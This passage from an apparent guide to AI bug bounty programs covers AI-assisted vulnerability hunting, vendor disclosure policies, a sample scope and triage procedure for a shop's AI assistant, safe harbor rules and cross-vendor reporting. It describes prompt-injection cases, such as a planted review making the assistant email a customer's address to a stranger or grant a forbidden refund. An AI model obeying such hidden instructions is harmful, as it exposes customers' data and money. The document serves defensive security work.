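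Yet at first, 80% of what the system flagged was false. The builders added a second bot whose only task was to disprove findings, and the false share fell to 60%. This is consistent with the 89% figure because the 60% applies to candidate findings inside the system, while the 89% applies to the vulnerabilities in its final output.

The size of the gap can be estimated. About 112 of the 126 findings were real (89%). If the builders discarded no real ones, the numbers at each error rate would be:

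| | 80% of candidates false | 60% of candidates false |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the system flags | 560 | 280 |
| Real ones | 112 | 112 |
| False ones removed before reporting | 434 | 154 |
| False ones that reach a program | 14 | 14 |

The true total is somewhere between the columns, because the error rate changed during the five months. Either way, someone had to remove well over a hundred false findings. When the hunters do this themselves, the program receives unusually reliable reports. If they sent every candidate, the program's reviewers would have to do the same work, and the hunters would not pay them for it.

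Confirmed reports aren't always paid, either. The 89% includes duplicates, which are real flaws that someone else reported first. PentesterLab (2026) reports 77 accepted findings. If that is out of all 126, about 35 others were duplicates. Duplicates will probably become more common as more people run similar tools against the same targets. HackerOne already sees this with open-source code, which several researchers may scan with AI at once.

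The best check on a finding is independent of a model's opinion. In May 2026, an analysis by Anthropic's Mythos model labeled five flaws in curl "confirmed", but the maintainers agreed with only one. XBOW, an AI system that reported 285 vulnerabilities and reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard, uses ordinary code to verify what its models find. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW, credits its success to this verification.

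A person can also do the checking. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in years, which could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. Tong's report included a complete environment for reproducing the attack, and the maintainers confirmed it within hours, while the same scanner's batch of 45 took them days.

For the shop assistant, a hunter could have ordinary code run the two-account marker test and pass on a finding only if the marker leaked. The model could then propose any number of attacks without its wrong guesses reaching the shop's reviewers.

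## Writing a scope and triaging reports: the programs compared

Most AI vendors don't tell researchers whether they accept reports of AI flaws. Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh took 264 vendors from the AI product lists of the market research firm Gartner. They looked for each vendor's disclosure policy on bounty platforms, through web searches and in security.txt files, where websites post their security contacts. They found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the vendors (36%), and only 48 (18%) had a policy that mentioned AI risks.

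The researchers sorted the vendors into three profiles:

| Profile | Vendors | Position on AI flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | Explain how to report them, though 8 of these vendors offer only an unpaid channel |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | Accept reports in general but don't mention AI |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | 96 have no reporting channel, and 7 refuse AI reports |

When a policy doesn't mention AI flaws, researchers have to guess whether they are in scope. Cursor's policy didn't mention them when Piao and colleagues examined it, although the company had already fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. In March 2026, Cursor rejected the report about invented addresses under an exclusion for prompt injection.

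Where policies did name a type of AI flaw, the researchers counted how often it was in scope:

| Type of flaw | Times mentioned | Times in scope | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 | 14% |

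The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but 1 in 7 is 14%. Each percentage is calculated only from the vendors that mention the flaw. The ten policies that accept prompt injection are 71% of the 14 that mention it, but about 4% of the 264 vendors. The counts predate Google's current AI program and OpenAI's safety program, because the researchers stopped tracking policies in August 2025.

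Vendors accepted 91% of the flaws that their policies defined by which security goal was broken, such as keeping customers' data separate. This is partly because a data leak is more serious than a wrong answer. But when scope is based on consequences, researchers and triagers also don't have to argue over whether an attack counts as an injection or a jailbreak.

### A one-page scope for the shop assistant

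The shop could publish these rules on HackerOne:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Products | The assistant on the shop's website, the order, email and refund functions it can call, and the test copy of the site. Flaws in the rented model itself go to its developer. |
| Rewarded harms | Another customer's data reaches someone who shouldn't have it. The assistant acts on another customer's account. The assistant issues a refund that the returns policy forbids. Hidden instructions in one person's text change what the assistant tells other customers. A working password or key leaks. |
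| No reward | Rude, false or forbidden answers that only the person asking sees, because no single fix stops them. A system prompt that contains no secret, because reading it gives no access to anything. Version numbers and scanner results without a demonstrated harm, because they don't show what the shop should fix. |
| Test accounts | Use two accounts registered with a HackerOne email alias. Plant test text only in reviews of the hidden test product. Stop and report if a stranger's data appears. |
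| Automation | Scanners and AI agents may run only on the test copy, at one request per second, with the researcher's HackerOne name in each request. A person must confirm every finding. |
| Evidence | Give the steps, times, conversation numbers, and the count of tries and successes. To prove a leak, show a random marker from the second account. |
| Rewards | Critical $5,000, High $2,000, Medium $750, Low $200. CVSS sets the starting grade, which rises to Critical if an attacker could collect sensitive data from a large share of customers. A forbidden refund is Medium, or High if an attacker can repeat it without limit. The shop pays once per missing check, and a way around a finished fix counts as a new flaw. |
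| Safe harbor | HackerOne's standard statement for AI research applies, whether or not a test finds a flaw. The shop restores test accounts that its filters suspend. |

The shop's list of rewarded harms follows Google's approach of paying for what the attacker achieves. Microsoft's Copilot rewards also depend on the type of flaw, which makes them harder to predict. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for companies, suggests naming flaw types from OWASP's list and adding plain statements of what the assistant must never do. One of its examples forbids any account changes for the current user. That rule wouldn't suit an assistant that issues refunds, so the shop forbids only refunds that break its returns policy.

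The rule on hidden instructions covers a case that existing programs treat inconsistently. Microsoft gives no grade to an injection that only changes the output, while HackerOne's guide rates it Critical if an attacker can poison the retrieved text so that every user sees misleading content. But HackerOne's *Core Ineligible Findings*, its default list of exclusions, includes "content spoofing and text injection issues". A triager could therefore reject a report of a review containing hidden instructions unless the shop names the harm in its scope. Ordinary enthusiastic reviews also influence the assistant, so a researcher should compare two reviews that differ only in the hidden instruction.

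HackerOne's guide is inconsistent about system prompts. Its sample severity table rates an assistant that reveals hidden prompts as High, worth $5,000, but a leak of the model's original prompt with no sensitive information as Low, worth $500. Microsoft doesn't consider prompt extraction a vulnerability, and Google (2023) accepted it only if the prompt contained sensitive information. The shop pays for a leaked password or key wherever it appears, so nobody has to decide how sensitive the rest of the prompt is.

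For rude or harmful answers, HackerOne suggests "flags", which are fixed payments for reaching a listed result by any method. For example, a prompt that produces an image containing blood might earn $250. This approach resembles OpenAI's and Anthropic's fixed sets of questions, and it suits a company that can retrain its model. The shop rents its model, so it could do little about the reports it paid for.

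Anthropic requires researchers to register accounts with a HackerOne alias and identify their requests, and the shop copies both rules. HackerOne recommends a test site with dummy data and a freeze on non-critical updates while researchers work. Since a standing program can't freeze its live product forever, the shop can instead keep the test copy on one version for a month at a time and announce each change. This also makes it practical to allow automation on the test copy, which few programs explicitly permit.

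The evidence rule has no minimum success rate, unlike OpenAI's, which requires an injection to work at least half the time. If a long random marker from the second account reaches an outside address even once, the data has leaked. The number of successes helps the shop judge how often customers are at risk. A report about a changed recommendation needs more repeated trials, because recommendations vary even without an attack.

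The reward amounts are HackerOne's suggested minimums for an AI product that already has some safety controls. For a well-tested product, HackerOne suggests doubling the Critical reward to $10,000 and at least doubling the others. The shop could start with the lower amounts and increase them when reports become rare.

The shop's payment rule for related flaws is closer to Anthropic's than to HackerOne's. HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards* advise paying in full for the first three reports that reveal a systemic flaw, then one discretionary bonus for the rest. At $2,000 per report, a researcher who reported seven pages lacking the same ownership check would earn $6,000 and possibly a bonus. Anthropic would pay once for the underlying issue. Paying for three reports rewards researchers who map the whole problem, but it also rewards those who reword the same finding, which AI makes easy.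 HackerOne lets a program depart from its standards if the program page explains the exception.

### Triage in eight steps

A triager can work through each report in this order:

1. **Scope.** Check that the report concerns a listed product and describes a rewarded harm. If another company owns the product, tell the researcher where to send the report.
2. **Reproduction.** Find the conversation in the server's logs, then repeat the steps up to 30 times.
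3. **Boundary crossed.** Identify whose text or request controlled something it shouldn't have, and which check failed to stop it.
4. **Person harmed.** Name who loses data, money or control of an account.
5. **Duplicate or shared cause.** Ask whether a fix for an earlier report would stop this attack too.
6. **Severity.** Start with the CVSS score, then adjust for the number of customers at risk and the harm to each.
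7. **Owner.** Give the report to the team that can add the missing check, with a deadline.
8. **Fix and retest.** Repeat the original attack, try a few variations, and tell the researcher the result.

Thirty tries give the triager about a 96% chance of seeing an attack that works 10% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If the attack works 5% of the time, the chance is about 79%, so the logs matter as much as the retest. The triager can confirm the flaw from a log entry of the assistant emailing a stranger, even if the attack never works again.

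Bugcrowd's triage guide puts the search for duplicates before reproduction. Under *HackerOne Process*, the published procedure of the software tools company GitLab, staff also close duplicates before they calculate a severity score and assign the report. The shop should search early too, because it takes little effort to catch exact copies. But prompt injection reports are duplicates when the same check is missing, even if the wording differs, so a triager has to find the causes before she can compare them.

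Programs are most likely to disagree at the boundary step. GitHub treats an injection as the user's responsibility if she chose to feed the content to the AI tool, because she decided to trust it. That argument is reasonable when a developer asks an agent to analyze a stranger's code, but it doesn't fit the shop, where the customer asks about a kettle and the shop's software chooses which reviews the model reads.

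Bugcrowd gives each type of flaw a baseline severity from P1 to P5 but leaves the final priority to the program owner. Its *Defining and Prioritizing AI Vulnerabilities for Security Testing* introduced categories for language models that overlap with OWASP's list. Prompts that exhaust an application's resources or crash it have the priority "Varies". A later version added categories for biased data. A category helps route a report, but the triager still has to work out the flaw's effect on the shop's customers.

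Closing a report too early can be expensive, because a later bypass then counts as a new flaw. In HackerOne's example, a program blocks a malicious script with a filter rule and has to pay the same bounty again when another script gets through. Bugcrowd warns that many AI failures are "behavior bugs" that take several rounds of fixes. The shop should keep the report open until ordinary code blocks the harm, and track improvements to the model's behavior separately.

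### Six reports

Here is how the shop's rules apply to six reports:

| Report | What decides it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant swears at the researcher | Scope: only she sees it | No reward; goes to the feedback form |
| The assistant recites its system prompt | Scope: the prompt contains no secret | No reward |
| The assistant refunds an order outside the returns policy | Boundary: the customer's words replaced a policy check, and the shop lost money | Medium, or High if she can repeat it without limit |
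| A review makes the assistant email another customer's postal address to a stranger | Person harmed: a customer who did nothing unusual | High, or Critical if it could reach a large share of customers |
| A Garak hit log with no explanation | Scope: no harm described | Closed, with an invitation to submit one confirmed finding |
| A changed number in a request opens another customer's chat | Severity: how easily an attacker can get the numbers | Medium to Critical |

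The refund could result from a model error, an unclear policy or an attack. The triager should check whether the order fell outside the policy and whether the refund function ran without checking this. There is no flaw if a support employee would have granted the same refund. But if the function issues any refund the model approves, the shop should fix it, even if this researcher needed 20 attempts.

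The severity of the two reports about customers' data depends heavily on details. HackerOne's standards treat the attacker as needing no special privileges, since anyone can open a shop account. If the chat numbers run in sequence and the attacker can read chats but not change them, the CVSS 3.1 score is 7.5, or High. If the numbers are long and random, HackerOne sets the attack's complexity to high, and the score drops to 5.9, or Medium. It returns to 7.5 if the researcher shows a reliable way to get the numbers, for example from another page that reveals them.

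HackerOne then raises the grade to Critical if an attacker can directly access sensitive personal data for multiple users and could use the flaw against much of the user base. Its list of sensitive data includes postal addresses, which customers often type into a support chat. The flaw would therefore probably be Critical if chat numbers were sequential.

The planted review scores 7.5 on CVSS if the customer's question doesn't count as user interaction, and 6.5 if it does. Microsoft didn't count a similar question in EchoLeak, and the shop shouldn't count this one either, because the assistant is there to answer questions. One review reaches only the customers who ask about that kettle, but an attacker who can post on hundreds of products could reach many more. HackerOne's AI guide is somewhat confusing, because it lists high-impact prompt injection as Critical but disclosure of another user's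 sensitive information as Medium in its sample table. The shop's rule about a large share of customers decides the severity.

Suppose each of the four vendors owned the shop assistant and applied its own rules. For Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, the table is based on their rules. For Google, it is based on SecurityWeek's account of its AI program and on Google's older rules. "Undecided" marks results that the rules don't settle.

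| Report | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude output | No bounty; possible content investigation | No bounty; use product feedback | Out of scope | Out of scope; report by email |
| System prompt with no secret | Not a vulnerability | Undecided; no reward under the 2023 criteria | Undecided; it may count as proprietary information | Undecided; probably a model response, so out of scope |
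| Undeserved refund | Undecided; the grades for injection cover harm to other users | Undecided; closest to unauthorized product usage | Undecided; must show plausible and material harm | Undecided; depends on whether code or the model failed |
| Review that emails out an address | Critical | Accepted as data exfiltration | Accepted if it works at least half the time | Undecided; depends on whether code or the model failed |
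| Raw Garak log | Rejected without analysis | Rejected without a verified threat | Rejected without demonstrated harm | Closed if false or theoretical; needs a proof of concept |
| Changed chat number | Accepted as a web flaw | Accepted outside the AI program | Accepted by the security program | Accepted as a flaw in code |

All four companies agree on how to handle the report of a flaw that can be exploited without AI and the two reports that show no harm. None has a rule that clearly settles the refund report, because their rules focus on users' data, accounts and the companies' own technology, while the shop's assistant controls money. A shop that copied any of these rulebooks would have to add its own rule for the refund flaw, which could cost it the most.

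### Legal protection for AI testing

In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, warning that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. A researcher who tests whether the shop assistant refuses refunds more often to customers with foreign names is looking for unfair treatment, and a prosecutor might not consider that security research. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing.

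HackerOne wrote its 2026 safe harbor to fill this gap. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* defines good-faith AI research as testing for "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to make the system or its users safer. The words "unintended outcome" extend the protection beyond conventional security flaws. A company that adopts the statement makes three promises:

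- It exempts the research, on a limited basis, from terms of service that would interfere with it.
- It won't sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections on an AI system in scope.
- If someone else takes legal action, it will make known, on request, that the research was in good faith.

The statement also lists conduct that may fall outside the protection, including withholding findings until the company pays, taking sensitive data, and copying the system to build a competitor. A researcher who disagrees with a $750 award should therefore hand over the details before disputing the grade.

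The promises apply to research "reported to us while this program is active", so read literally, they don't protect someone who tests the assistant and finds nothing to report. *Safe Harbor*, HackerOne's own guide to its standard statements, warns that tying protection to terms accepted at submission makes it unclear whether earlier testing is protected. The shop's scope avoids this gap by covering tests that find no flaw.

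Anthropic promises legal protection for research that it considers, "in our sole determination", to be in good faith. HackerOne advises against letting the company alone decide this, and recommends that the company and the researcher look to common research practice if they disagree. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy, the fields for both of the platform's standard safe harbors are empty, which suggests that Anthropic relies on its own wording. GitHub goes further than HackerOne's AI statement by explicitly promising not to take legal action over accidental violations of its policy.

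A researcher can also lose her account without any legal action. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed legal protection against lawsuits and technical protection against account termination. HackerOne's statement waives some terms of service but doesn't mention suspensions, and an automatic filter won't distinguish an authorized tester's suspicious prompt from anyone else's. The shop therefore promises to restore test accounts.

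The shop can't make this promise for the developer of its model. If the developer bans the shop's API key because of attack prompts, the assistant could stop working for every customer. Before opening the program, the shop should ask the developer in writing which tests it allows, use a separate key for the test copy, and publish any limits. HackerOne's third promise would at least help a researcher show that the shop had authorized her work.

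Piao and colleagues found a safe harbor clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of those that didn't. The AI policies were also more complete in other ways, so the difference may reflect more experienced security teams. A safe harbor doesn't change what a program pays for, so the shop could protect someone who tests its assistant for biased answers without owing her a bounty.

### Reporting flaws that no bounty covers

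Content problems such as discrimination, toxic output and misinformation made up 41% of the public AI incidents that Piao and colleagues analyzed, but only 5% of vendors accept them in their disclosure policies. The 41% figure is probably too high because the incident database relies heavily on news coverage. Even so, people who notice these problems need somewhere to report them. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors track them through a separate channel and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm, though they don't argue that bounties should pay for such reports.

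A flaw that affects several companies creates more work for the person who finds it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems let people report anonymously, and eight shared reports or coordinated with other organizations. Many AI researchers didn't know which reporting channels existed.

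The team consulted 49 people from 32 organizations and had some security researchers file reports on real flaws they had found earlier. Reporters wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act. A developer may need to know the model's version, how the user reached it (through a website, an API or another company's product), and where the user was, since laws differ between countries. Most existing forms have a field for the model's name but either omit these other details or leave them to an open text box.

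FLARE-AI, the team's open-source reporting system, is meant to satisfy both groups by asking a few classification questions, then showing only the relevant fields. Its form has 17 to 30 fields, six of them required. It accepts any kind of AI flaw or incident and produces a machine-readable report. The reporter can download the report and send it herself, or have the system send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once.

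FLARE-AI also gives guidance on child sexual abuse material, which only one of the 12 existing systems did. Possessing or sending such images can be a crime regardless of intent, so a researcher who attaches one as evidence could break the law and put the recipient at legal risk too.

Sending one report to every affected program can conflict with bounty rules. Anthropic forbids researchers to reveal even the existence of a flaw in its systems to a third party without written permission, but it promises not to restrict reports about similar flaws in other companies' services. HackerOne's standards require a researcher who finds a new flaw in a shared component to tell the component's owner first. The researcher can tell other affected programs once a patch exists, the details are public, or the owner or HackerOne has coordinated the disclosure.

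Suppose a researcher finds that the shop's rented model treats any review with a certain layout as a message from the shop, and that another retailer's assistant has the same weakness. She should first report the model's behavior to its developer and ask when she may tell others. If she has also shown that the shop's server emails orders to unregistered addresses because it lacks a check, she can report that flaw to the shop immediately, without describing the weakness in the model. Once the developer agrees, she could use a FLARE-AI report to send the details to the other retailers and a coordinator such as CERT.

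To make this easier, Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to its developer or name the developer and link to its policy. The shop should do both, but it also has to decide whether to pay for the reports it forwards. HackerOne considers outside components part of a company's product if the company chose to use them, and advises programs to pay if a report leads them to act. The shop should therefore pay for the report about the layout if it responds by restricting its email function, even though the developer has to correct the model. Anthropic offers $100, at its discretion, for a flaw that a third party fixes in coordination with Anthropic.

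A shared report doesn't settle who must fix the flaw. With FLARE-AI, Spira and colleagues might have filled in one form about the invented addresses, and a coordinator could have discussed the flaw with every recipient at once, but each recipient could still have given the same reply.
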